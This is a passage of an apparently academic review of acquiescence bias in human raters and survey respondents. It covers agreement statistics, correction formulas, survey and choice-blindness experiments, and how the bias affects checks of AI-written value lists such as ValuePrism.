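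Kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they model the answers raters give without judging. Kappa treats raters as saying yes at their usual rate. Gwet assumed that they are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. An acquiescent rater is neither certain nor flipping a coin, but says yes to items they haven't considered. Under Gwet's assumption, a long run of yeses counts as certainty, so AC1 is high in the very case where acquiescence is the concern. Kappa has the opposite weakness because it unrealistically treats raters as if they might be guessing on every item.

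Two recent AI papers use these measures. In *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of the economic guidance that language models give in India, validators approved nearly all the translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The researchers called kappa uninformative, reported PABAK instead and described agreement as almost perfect. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 for some sets of items because one annotator gave the same answer every time. The researchers took the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who never varies has not shown that they can tell good items from bad. If one annotator always said yes and the other said yes 95% of the time, AC1 would be about 0.95.

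*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) handles skewed data more cautiously. The study compared how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic failed when recommending products, and found that the type of failure matched in 95.1% of cases. The same type accounted for over 96% of each company's failures, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. The researchers called the resulting kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than the raw percentage. They also reasoned that if the skew explained everything, agreement would not change with a brand's prominence, but they found that it did.

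Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main measure in advance, since choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the most flattering one. They recommend reporting it with the share of yes answers, raw agreement, and at least one alternative measure. This tells readers more about consistency, but not about validity.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared leaning

Hiring more raters makes an approval rate more precise. The ValuePrism quality study collected about 63,000 judgments, three for each of about 21,000 items. If those judgments were independent, the standard error of the 97% approval rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore a very small part of the uncertainty about how many items belong.

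Averaging over many raters tends to cancel out random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but not a leaning towards yes, because everyone errs in the same direction. As the number of raters grows, the average approval of items that do not belong gets closer to f, which is 92.8% in World 2.

Majority voting makes the problem worse. In World 2, a single rater approves an item that does not belong 92.8% of the time, a majority of three does so 98.5% of the time, and a majority of five 99.7%. Majority voting improves accuracy only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about the item, and here each rater is usually wrong.

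Requiring unanimous approval is stricter, but three raters in World 2 would still all approve 80% of the items that do not belong. Ten raters would all approve 47% of them if their mistakes were independent. Independence is doubtful for value lists, because all the raters read the same instructions and the same explanation of why the item is relevant. If the explanation wrongly persuades one rater, it will probably persuade many of the others, and unanimity among ten will be nearly as common as among three.

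### What a low rate of reported gaps shows

The same reasoning applies to coverage. Suppose that raters never report a gap in a complete list. Then

reported gaps = (share of lists with a gap) × (chance that a rater notices and reports it).

If the 0.35% rate of suggestions in the ValuePrism quality study is a share of the lists that raters reviewed, the equation allows very different conclusions:

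| Chance that a rater notices and reports a gap | Share of lists with a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0.35% | 100% |

In the bottom row of the table, every list has a gap and raters report about one in 286 of those gaps. We can't tell from the 0.35% alone which row is closest to the truth. A low reporting rate is good evidence of completeness only if raters would usually report a gap when there is one.

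*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI models that monitor automated customer transactions for errors. The monitor caught only about a fifth of the known types of error, so the researchers estimated the true error rate by dividing the reported rate by that fraction. When the monitor reported no errors, they concluded that they could not put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

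They also warn against using a detection rate measured at a different level from the reports. For a value list, the chance of noticing one particular missing item is different from the chance of noticing that the list lacks something. A list with five gaps gives a rater five chances to spot one, and some omissions are much easier to notice than others.

If raters sometimes report gaps that aren't real, the equation needs another term for false reports. In principle, all of the 0.35% could be false reports about complete lists. The table therefore gives an upper limit for each noticing rate, but it doesn't help determine the actual rate.

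Even if we knew the true share of lists with a gap, we could not calculate their average coverage, because that also depends on how many items each incomplete list lacks. Suppose 35% of lists have a gap and every list contains seven items that belong. Average coverage is about 96% if each incomplete list lacks one item, but 82.5% if each lacks seven.

### What would identify the share that belongs

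The most direct way to find q is to estimate s and f separately. Researchers can have raters judge some items whose correct answers are known, then put the resulting estimates into the correction formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this procedure for AI models that grade other models' answers and calls the items with known answers a calibration set.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. In the calibration set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so s was 0.87 and f was 0.03. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. They had to assume that its error rates were the same for pairs of human comments, which the calibration set did not include. Value lists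 raise the same difficulty, because raters who reject an absurd item may still approve a plausible one that doesn't belong. An estimate of f based on absurd items would then be too low.

The correction is also unreliable when s and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. It divides any error in the numerator by the small difference between them. In World 2, that difference is only 0.07. Underestimating f by one percentage point would raise the estimate of q from 60% to 65%, and overestimating f by one point would lower the estimate to 53%. In World 1, the same errors would hardly change the estimate.

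An upper limit on f is useful even without an exact value. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on error rates in this way for AI models, whose mistakes may be related because the models share training data. If raters approve no more than a share F of the items that do not belong, then

q ≥ (A − F) / (1 − F).

If raters approved at most 50% of the items that don't belong, a 97% approval rate would mean that at least 94% of all items belong. If that limit were 80%, the guarantee would fall to 85%, and at 95% it would fall to 40%. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how often raters reject items that don't belong.

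The individual votes contain more information than the published totals. Among 21,000 items, all three raters would reject about 14 in World 1 and 3 in World 2. About 88 items in World 1 and 121 in World 2 would get exactly one approval. Statisticians can use such patterns to estimate q, s and f without knowing any correct answers, but they have to assume that raters make their mistakes independently.

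*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows why three raters are too few to check the assumption that their mistakes are independent. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (q, plus a separate s and f for each rater), so the data are just enough to solve for them, with nothing left to test the model. A fourth rater would leave six numbers for testing, but even passing those tests would not prove that the mistakes were independent.

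The calculation finds two groups of items that raters treat differently, but no number of votes can show that one group belongs on the list and the other doesn't. Raters might be separating clear explanations from confusing ones while approving relevant and irrelevant values equally often. To rule this out, researchers need some items whose place on the list they have established without relying on the same kind of approval.

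## Survey experiments on yes-saying and on accepting vague statements

Many survey questions ask people to agree or disagree with a ready-made statement. Here too, researchers have to interpret a yes without a record of what the person really thinks, so they compare answers to a statement with answers to its opposite.

### Measuring yes-saying with opposite statements

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) describes a classic experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to judge either the statement that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime or the statement that social conditions are more responsible than individuals. The two groups should therefore hold the same opinions on average. If people answer consistently, the share who agree with one statement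 will equal the share who disagree with the other.

Suppose that 60% of one group agree that individuals are more responsible, and 55% of the other group agree that social conditions are. These figures add up to 115%, but they would add up to 100% if everyone answered yes or no consistently. The extra 15 points are the share of people who would say yes to both statements minus the share who would say no to both. So at least 15% of people would contradict themselves by agreeing with both. The comparison doesn't show who these people are, and it wouldn't detect yes-sayers at all if equally many people habitually said no.

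Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts applied this design to political rumours in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025). They found that of 28 earlier studies that asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 asked them to agree with it, say yes to it or mark it true. They then ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions, each in its original wording and a reversed one, and randomly assigned which version of each question a person saw. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the claim when doing so meant giving an affirmative answer, such as "agree" or "yes".

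Some of the gaps were very large. When the survey stated that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, 64% of people endorsed the claim. When it stated the reverse, only 22% endorsed the claim by rejecting the statement. Hill and Roberts model such answers as

Y(p) = Y* + δ  and  Y(n) = Y* − δ,

where Y(p) is the endorsement measured with the original wording, Y(n) the endorsement measured with the reversed wording, Y* the true level of belief and δ the acquiescence bias. The average of the two measurements estimates the belief, and half the gap estimates the bias. For the FBI question, this gives a belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points, so the original wording overstated the belief by about half.

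Hill and Roberts report that acquiescence can inflate estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions by up to 50%, though the effect was much smaller on many questions. On 35 questions with a clear logical opposite, the mean effect was 8.9 points. Their correction assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both wordings, which they could not test, so they advise researchers to also publish the results for each wording separately.

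One objection is that people may misread statements containing "not". Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer cite a 1961 experiment in which people judging statements about numbers made errors on 2% of the affirmative statements and 35% of those containing "not", such as "6 is not an even number". When most people hold a belief, such errors could explain part of the gap between agreement with a statement and disagreement with its opposite. In one of Hill and Roberts's questions, 80% of people agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept it. If 35% of people had misread the second statement, disagreement would have fallen from 80% to 59% even without yes-saying.

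Misreading cannot explain the gaps for unpopular beliefs, because it pushes answers towards an even split. Hill and Roberts found that 24% of people agreed that ordinary citizens sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the reversed statement. If people had overlooked its "not", the second figure would have been higher than the first.

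Both of these questions are about what people ought to do, so yes-saying isn't limited to questions about facts that respondents have forgotten. But respondents still have to give their own view to answer them, which they don't have to do when asked whether something is relevant. It is therefore easier to say yes sincerely to a question about relevance, and a careful person has one less reason to say no.

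### Why people say yes

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have shown that some people will agree with almost any assertion. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence: politeness, deference to the person asking, and low effort. These explanations lead to different predictions about paid raters.

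If acquiescence comes from an agreeable personality, the same raters should say yes more often than others on every task, and replacing them should change the approval rate. The effect should also be weaker online than in an interview, because no interviewer is present to offend.

Deference depends on what respondents think the researcher believes. An agree-or-disagree question can suggest that the researcher accepts the statement, and people who feel they have lower status may go along with it. Paid raters have another reason to agree, because the researcher decides whether to accept their work. If deference explains their approval, it would fall if instructions like those for ValuePrism stopped presenting the items as relevant. Raters might also defer to the model that wrote the items, which is different from deferring to an employer.

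The remaining explanation is that saying yes takes less effort. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a theory that people briefly accept a statement in the course of understanding it. To reject it, they have to reconsider it, and they skip that step if they are tired or don't care. Approval should then be highest when raters are in a hurry, when items are difficult, and towards the end of a long batch. The ValuePrism raters probably had only seconds for each item, so the theory predicts a lot of yes-saying among them.

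The survey evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Hill and Roberts found acquiescence even when they paid people for correct answers, so a small financial incentive is not enough to remove it. They also found more of it among strong conservatives and strong liberals than among people without firm political leanings. Hill calls this surprising in *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute. People who pay little attention to politics might seem more likely to agree without much thought.

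### Inattentive and fraudulent respondents

In the corrected version of the same data, people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most, another surprising pattern that turned out to come largely from bad respondents. Hill and Roberts had originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, in line with research going back to 1960. Andrés Cruz, Adam Bouyamourn and Joseph Ornstein then discovered that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above". Those extreme values were enough to reverse the result. Hill and Roberts published a correction and called for further study.

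Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, tested three possible reasons in August 2025. Highly educated people might defer to researchers on details they half remember, or they might be unwilling to admit they are unsure. Or some of them might have lied about their qualifications, and people who do that may also answer carelessly. The team repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform, Lucid (now part of Cint), and with 3,036 people on a panel run by Bovitz, which could check each person's stated education against an existing profile.

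The results on Lucid were much the same as before. The average gap between the two wordings was 11.7 points, compared with 14.7 in the original survey, and it again grew with education. On the Bovitz panel the gap was only 4.9 points and was unrelated to education. One question was about the false story that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio were eating pets. Among Lucid respondents who claimed a postgraduate degree, the wording of this question changed the apparent level of belief by nearly 25 points. The wording made no significant difference in any education group on the Bovitz panel.

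Cruz and colleagues concluded that the education pattern was an artifact of inattentive and fraudulent respondents, though a weaker version remained even among Lucid respondents who had passed every attention check. The results also suggest that much of the yes-saying in online surveys comes from people who are barely taking part. Some acquiescence remained on the better panel, however, where the 4.9-point gap was far too large to be due to chance.

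These figures give a rough idea of how much damage yes-saying could do to an approval rate. Suppose that a share c of judgments are automatic yeses, and that careful raters wrongly approve 20% of the items that don't belong. The overall chance of approving such an item is then

f = c + (1 − c) × 0.20.

If c is between 5% and 15%, the range of the gaps in these surveys, f is between 24% and 32%, so raters would still reject most of the bad items. For f to reach the 92.8% in the earlier example, where 40% of items don't belong, about 91% of judgments would have to be automatic. Yes-saying at the levels survey researchers usually find is therefore unlikely to make an approval rate worthless by itself. The main cause would have to be a lenient standard or values too broad to reject.

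The comparison is only approximate, because judging seven similar items in a row may encourage more automatic answers than a varied political survey does. Acquiescence is also hard to see in the overall approval rate when most items belong. If 95% of items belong and careful raters approve all of them, automatic yeses in 10% of judgments will add at most half a percentage point to the approval rate, all of it from items that the raters should have rejected.

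Some careless raters click at random instead of always saying yes. Random clicks on a yes-or-no question would produce rejections half the time. Only 3% of the judgments in the ValuePrism quality study were rejections, so at most 6% can have been random. This limit doesn't cover a person or script that ticked yes every time, because that would have produced no rejections.

### Survey answers written by AI

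Since 2025, researchers have also had to consider whether a respondent is human. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser and complete a survey unaided. They gave the tests to 211 people in person and to several commercial and purpose-built agents. Five tests caught many agents but hardly any people. The most effective measured typing, for example whether it was unnaturally fast or regular. Others used instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see.

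They then used the five tests on seven survey platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% had failed any of them. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% among 100 respondents from Mechanical Turk, where Sorensen and colleagues had recruited raters for the ValuePrism quality study. Some of these respondents may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers.

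The suspect responses also changed a result. Participants rated how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI, and the average rating was 2.47 in responses that failed the tests, compared with 1.04 in those that passed. Mechanical Turk respondents therefore appeared much more tolerant of the practice than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses.

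Other researchers think the problem is smaller. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. Mechanical Turk was again the exception, with about 16% of 400 responses flagged. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, concluded that the flagged answers probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. Prolific funded the study and employs Gordon. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot test the detection tool. In a later letter, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, replied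 that Westwood and others overstate their case and confuse separate risks.

The ValuePrism quality study dates from 2023, before AI agents that could take surveys were widely available, so these failure rates should not be applied to it. They matter more for approval studies run today. Even if an agent had good reasons to approve a model-written list, its approval would not be evidence of what people think.

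People who take part themselves may still get help from a chatbot, mostly with written answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after being asked not to. An updated version of that article, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In a survey about a value list, the open question is about what the list is missing. Raters who use a chatbot to answer it will tend to report the gaps a language model would find, and a list written by a language model may be least likely to have those gaps.

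### Agreeing with a statement or choosing a specific answer

Some researchers avoid yes-saying by not asking people to agree with anything. For example, a survey can ask people to rate their health as excellent, good, fair or bad, instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues call the rating question item-specific because its answers are specific to the topic. It has no "agree" option for an inattentive person to choose by default.

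Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments in the European Social Survey, which uses representative samples from many countries. Each person answered the same questions in both formats, about an hour apart. For each format, they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in answers that is not random error, and validity, the share of the remaining variation that reflects people's opinions rather than how they use the scale. Multiplying the two gives the quality of the question, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average quality across countries.

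| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or true/untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The item-specific questions did much better on every topic, and adding points to the agree/disagree scale didn't help. On the immigration topics, the difference came mostly from validity, meaning that each person's habits in using the agree/disagree scale carried over from one question to the next. These habits include acquiescence and individual ways of interpreting the scale, since "strongly disagree" can express an extreme opinion or great confidence in a moderate one.

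The table leaves out a third question about doctors, which asked whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21, while one of the agree/disagree versions scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that people could not answer because they don't know what doctors hide. Raters who have no idea whether a value bears on a situation would have the same problem, and a better scale wouldn't fix it.

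In *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), Yphtach Lelkes and Rebecca Weiss used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare agree/disagree and specific questions about political efficacy, the feeling that one can influence politics. The specific questions were no more reliable and no better at predicting related answers, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do little harm or specific questions don't fix it.

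Their study covers one topic in one country, whereas Saris and colleagues found the same pattern on four topics in up to 23 countries. But the two teams also judged quality differently, and checking answers against related answers is an imperfect test if both contain the same bias. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) examines that problem in 160 tests of how measures of attitudes such as populism, conspiracism and sexism relate to each other. Acquiescence severely distorted the strength of some relationships and reversed the direction of others.

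A simple model shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose that two agree/disagree scales measure unrelated attitudes, and that each person's tendency to say yes adds the same amount, δ, to both scores. The covariance between the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then

measured covariance = true covariance + variance of δ.

Differences in how readily people say yes will make unrelated attitudes look related, and can make a weakly negative relationship look positive.

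This applies to value lists when raters answer several questions about the same item. Raters who tend to say yes will approve both the item and its valence, so the second approval may seem to confirm the first when both come from the same habit. Sorensen and colleagues found a modest correlation between Kaleido's relevance scores and people's judgments, which is safer in this respect. The scores came from a model trained on other data, so the raters' habits could not have inflated the correlation.

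None of these format experiments measures how much a yes-or-no question about relevance exaggerates the share of items that belong. Saris and colleagues studied how well questions distinguish between people, whereas an approval study is meant to distinguish between items. Their results do suggest asking instead how much honesty matters in a situation, with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal".

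### Rating and ranking values

Values are especially hard to measure with agree/disagree questions because nearly all of them are desirable. Schrage (2021), in *Tipping scales*, reports an experiment by Jerry Timbrook, Jolene Smyth and Kristen Olson with 1,002 returned postal surveys. About half the surveys asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Helping my community is important to me", and the others asked how well the statements described them, from "not at all" to "completely". On half of the positively worded statements, people gave measurably lower scores on the self-description scale. Answers on that scale also varied more, and fewer people ticked the same answer repeatedly.

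Some of this difference comes from the scales. The self-description scale has four answers that express at least a little agreement and one that expresses none, so people who agree can show more precisely how much. This would be useful for a list of values that raters nearly always approve, but it is a drawback for statements that most people reject, because all the rejections end up in one category.

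Ranking forces people to choose between values. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared it with rating in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), using the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States. The survey listed 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. Some respondents rated the importance of each quality separately, while others picked the most and least important ones.

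Rankings and ratings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but only the rankings showed a clear contrast between parents who favoured independence and those who favoured conformity. The contrast was missing from the ratings because people who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too.

Ranking itself produces part of the contrast. Everyone's ranks add up to the same total, so moving one value up must move another down. If the ranks of n values vary equally, the correlations between them must average −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.08 for 13 values. Rankings can therefore make values look opposed when people see no conflict between them.

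In a follow-up, *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin traced much of the difference between ratings and rankings to respondents who gave nearly all the qualities the same rating. When they excluded these respondents, the ratings looked more like the rankings, which suggests that careless rating was part of the problem. Gregory Maio and colleagues concluded in *Rankings, Ratings, and the Measurement of Values* (1996) that ratings were the more valid measure, arguing that ranking can force people to draw distinctions they don't believe in.

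In *The Measurement of Personal Values in Survey Research* (2000), John McCarty and L. J. Shrum had people pick their most and least important values before rating the whole list. This spread the ratings out more than having people rate the values straight away. People could still give two values the same score, so the method encouraged comparisons without forcing a difference between every pair.

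Yes-saying can also vary by country. *Clusters of cultures*, which examines how Europeans rate statements about family values and gender roles, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A difference in approval between two countries may therefore reflect answering habits as well as values. An international version of the ValuePrism agreement study would have this problem.

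Research on ranking applies only partly to relevance judgments. Ranking can show whether raters see any difference between values they would have approved if asked about each one separately. For the lie to a friend, they would probably rank honesty near the top and a vague value such as respect lower. But a ranking can't measure correctness, because it has a first and a last place whether all of the values belong or none of them do.

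### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

In his 1949 paper *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated how readily people accept vague descriptions of themselves. He gave a personality test to 39 of his students. A week later each student received what looked like an individual assessment, but all of them got the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Another was that the student was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

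The students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. They also judged each of the 13 statements separately, and on average accepted about ten as true of themselves. When Forer revealed the trick, they could see that their approval was not evidence of whether the test worked.

The students, often seen as gullible, may have been right about most of the statements, since nearly everyone wants to be liked. Their mistake was to treat an accurate description as evidence of a good test. Researchers can make the same mistake with value lists. When a rater correctly says that respect bears on a situation, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model chose respect because it suited that situation.

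The amount that an approval tells us about fit can be expressed as a ratio:

approval of the item in this situation / approval of the same item in other situations.

If 97% of raters approve respect in one situation and 90% approve it in situations picked at random, the ratio is 1.08, and an approval is very little evidence that respect fits that situation especially well. If 97% approve honesty for the lie to a friend and 30% approve it elsewhere, the ratio is 3.2, and an approval is stronger evidence. An approval study that shows each item only with the situation the model wrote it for measures the first percentage but not the second.

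Forer's study was a demonstration in one class, whose students had reason to trust him as their teacher, and it had no comparison group. Later psychologists ran more careful tests. In *Why Horoscopes Are True* (1974), C. R. Snyder found that people rated the same description as more accurate when they believed an astrologer had based it on their exact date of birth than when they believed it was true of people in general. *The "Barnum Effect" in Personality Assessment* (1985), a review by D. H. Dickson and I. W. Kelly, found good support for this effect of believing a description is personal. It also found that people accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones.

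A rater checking a value list has less reason to be flattered, because the items describe a situation, not the rater. Other parts of the effect apply better to value lists. The items are usually positive, and each comes with an explanation linking it to the situation, which may make a general value seem specially chosen. The hedging in some ValuePrism explanations, such as the one about the friend's coupon, also resembles Forer's statement about being both outgoing and reserved.

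### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

Asking raters to explain their approvals may not reveal which ones were automatic. An experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg suggests that a good explanation is weak evidence of an earlier judgment. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they gave 160 volunteers in Sweden a paper survey and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements about either general moral principles or current issues such as government surveillance of email.

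The survey used a magic trick to reverse two of the statements after participants had rated them. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper with the original statements, exposing the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now saw their rating next to a statement that it should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

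Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier, and the researchers counted 53% who did so without any hesitation about their position on at least one reversed statement. Hall and Johansson had earlier coined the term *choice blindness* for this failure to notice a mismatch between one's choice and its outcome.

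Andrés Rieznik and colleagues partly confirmed the finding in a similar experiment with political statements in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). People again accepted altered answers, but they were much harder to mislead about some opinions than others, depending on how strongly and confidently they held them. They were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they did not report a change, so they may have sensed that something was wrong. Some participants in such experiments may also notice a change and keep quiet out of politeness, in which case part of the effect is another form of acquiescence. Hall and colleagues had found in separate research that altered answers could shift people's voting intentions, but Rieznik and colleagues did not find this in Argentina.

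The comparison with value lists is loose. Participants accepted the reversed statements because they believed they were defending their own answers, but raters aren't told that they wrote the model's list. Participants had also given personal opinions, which raters don't need in order to judge whether a value is relevant. Honesty is relevant to a lie whether or not someone thinks the lie is justified, so reversing a rater's opinion of the lie wouldn't change the judgment that honesty is relevant.

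Valence is more vulnerable to this problem because reversing a valence label is much like reversing a statement. Someone who sees "loyalty opposes gambling with the boss" may find a reason for it, and could find one just as easily if the label were "supports". A rater's written justification therefore shows that the label can be defended, not that the rater would have chosen it.

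## Experiments on listing values unaided and recognising them when shown

Researchers can find out what people would have chosen themselves by having them write a list before they see one. Decision researchers have tried this with *objectives*, the things a person wants from a decision, such as good pay or a convenient location. People usually recognise many more objectives on a prepared list than they wrote down. This gap is a reason to use machine-written lists, since they may remind people of values they hold but would not have mentioned. It also means that people are poor judges of whether such a list is complete.

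### Writing a list and then ticking one

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies with business students that followed the same four steps. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then saw a "master list" of about 30 objectives and ticked the relevant ones. Next, they matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. A ticked objective counted as *self-generated* if it matched something the participant had written, and as *recognised* if it did not. Finally, participants ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

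In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. Among the 62 who completed the forms correctly, students ticked an average of 13.6 objectives. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when shown them. In their own lists, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first.

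People are more likely to think of the objectives that matter most to them, but they still overlook some. Of the objectives students ticked, 56% were ones they had recognised when shown but had not listed themselves. If importance had made no difference to what they remembered, about 98% of students would have missed at least one of their top five, rather than 71%, and the average student would have missed 2.8 of them, rather than 1.4.

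These students ranked their objectives right after the matching step, when they could see which ones were their own. They might have ranked those higher to seem competent, or overrated the others because they had guessed the purpose of the study. In the second study, 70 executive MBA students picked their ten most important objectives and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. Of these students, 79% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 35% had missed the most important one. Within the top ten, self-generated objectives had an average rank of 5.1 and recognised ones 5.8, so the two kinds were close in importance.

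In the third study, Bond and colleagues gave students who were still choosing a summer internship a week to think about their objectives. They encouraged the students to consult other people and sent a reminder partway through. For the 28 who finished, the gap between the objectives they listed and those they recognised was about the same as in the earlier groups.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
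|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school, already chosen | Business school, already chosen | Internship, not yet chosen |
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Only in the first study did recognised objectives significantly outnumber self-generated ones, so it is safest to say that people missed about half.

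Participants may have left objectives out because they put little effort into their lists. Bond and colleagues reply that people who wrote the fewest objectives should then have recognised the most, but the two counts had a slight positive correlation in the first study (r = 0.18, not significant). This is a weak test, because someone who cares about many things will tend to write and tick more objectives. The third study is better evidence against this explanation because students had a week to prepare, though that doesn't show how much thinking they did.

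Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's consulting work for Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquired firms. Keeney began helping the company work out its objectives in 1995. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about areas such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise a written list afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had mentioned only 14 of them, or 36%. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list expressed what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate checklists would have been, because an executive who doubted one or two entries had little reason to object to the whole list.

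### Did people mean the extra ticks?

Yes-saying could produce the same pattern. Someone who writes six objectives and then ticks eight more because they sound sensible will appear to have a large recognition gap without having forgotten anything.

The participants were at least willing to leave boxes blank, ticking about half of each master list, whereas raters in the ValuePrism quality study approved items in 97% of judgments. Bond and colleagues also argue that participants had little reason to pad their answers to seem thorough, because they were anonymous. That argument is doubtful for the second and third studies, in which the researchers emailed each person an individual list.

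The importance ratings are better evidence. About five days after the ticking in the third study, participants rated each objective they had ticked from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). Bond and colleagues added two more objectives to everyone's list. One was a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which no participant had mentioned and which was not on the master list. The other was a baseline, improving one's communication skills, which only five people had ticked. The average ratings were:

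- bogus objective: 2.9
- baseline objective: 4.7
- recognised objectives: 6.8
- self-generated objectives: 7.4

People were therefore not giving high ratings to whatever was in front of them. The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how many ticks were insincere. Suppose that objectives people ticked without meaning it would score 4.7, like the baseline, and that the rest would score 7.4, like the self-generated ones. If x is the insincere share of the recognised objectives, then

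6.8 = 4.7x + 7.4(1 − x),

which makes x about 22%. If insincere ticks would score only 2.9, like the bogus objective, x falls to 13%. In either case, the average student still recognised at least six objectives that they cared about and had not written down. The estimate would be too low if people who tick too readily also give generous ratings.

The bogus objective used as a control appeared only at the rating stage, so the study did not measure how often people would tick an irrelevant objective on the master list. It was also a single item, rated by 28 people. Interns seldom expect to mentor employees, so this objective was easy to dismiss, and a more plausible one might have scored higher.

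The size of the gap also depends on the master list, which the researchers wrote. The internship list had separate entries for becoming more attractive to employers, for a possible offer from the same firm and for a job the student would like to do full-time. Dividing one broad aim into several entries gives people more to recognise. But participants also matched their own objectives to the list loosely, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. The figure of one half therefore applies to these lists and could be quite different for others.

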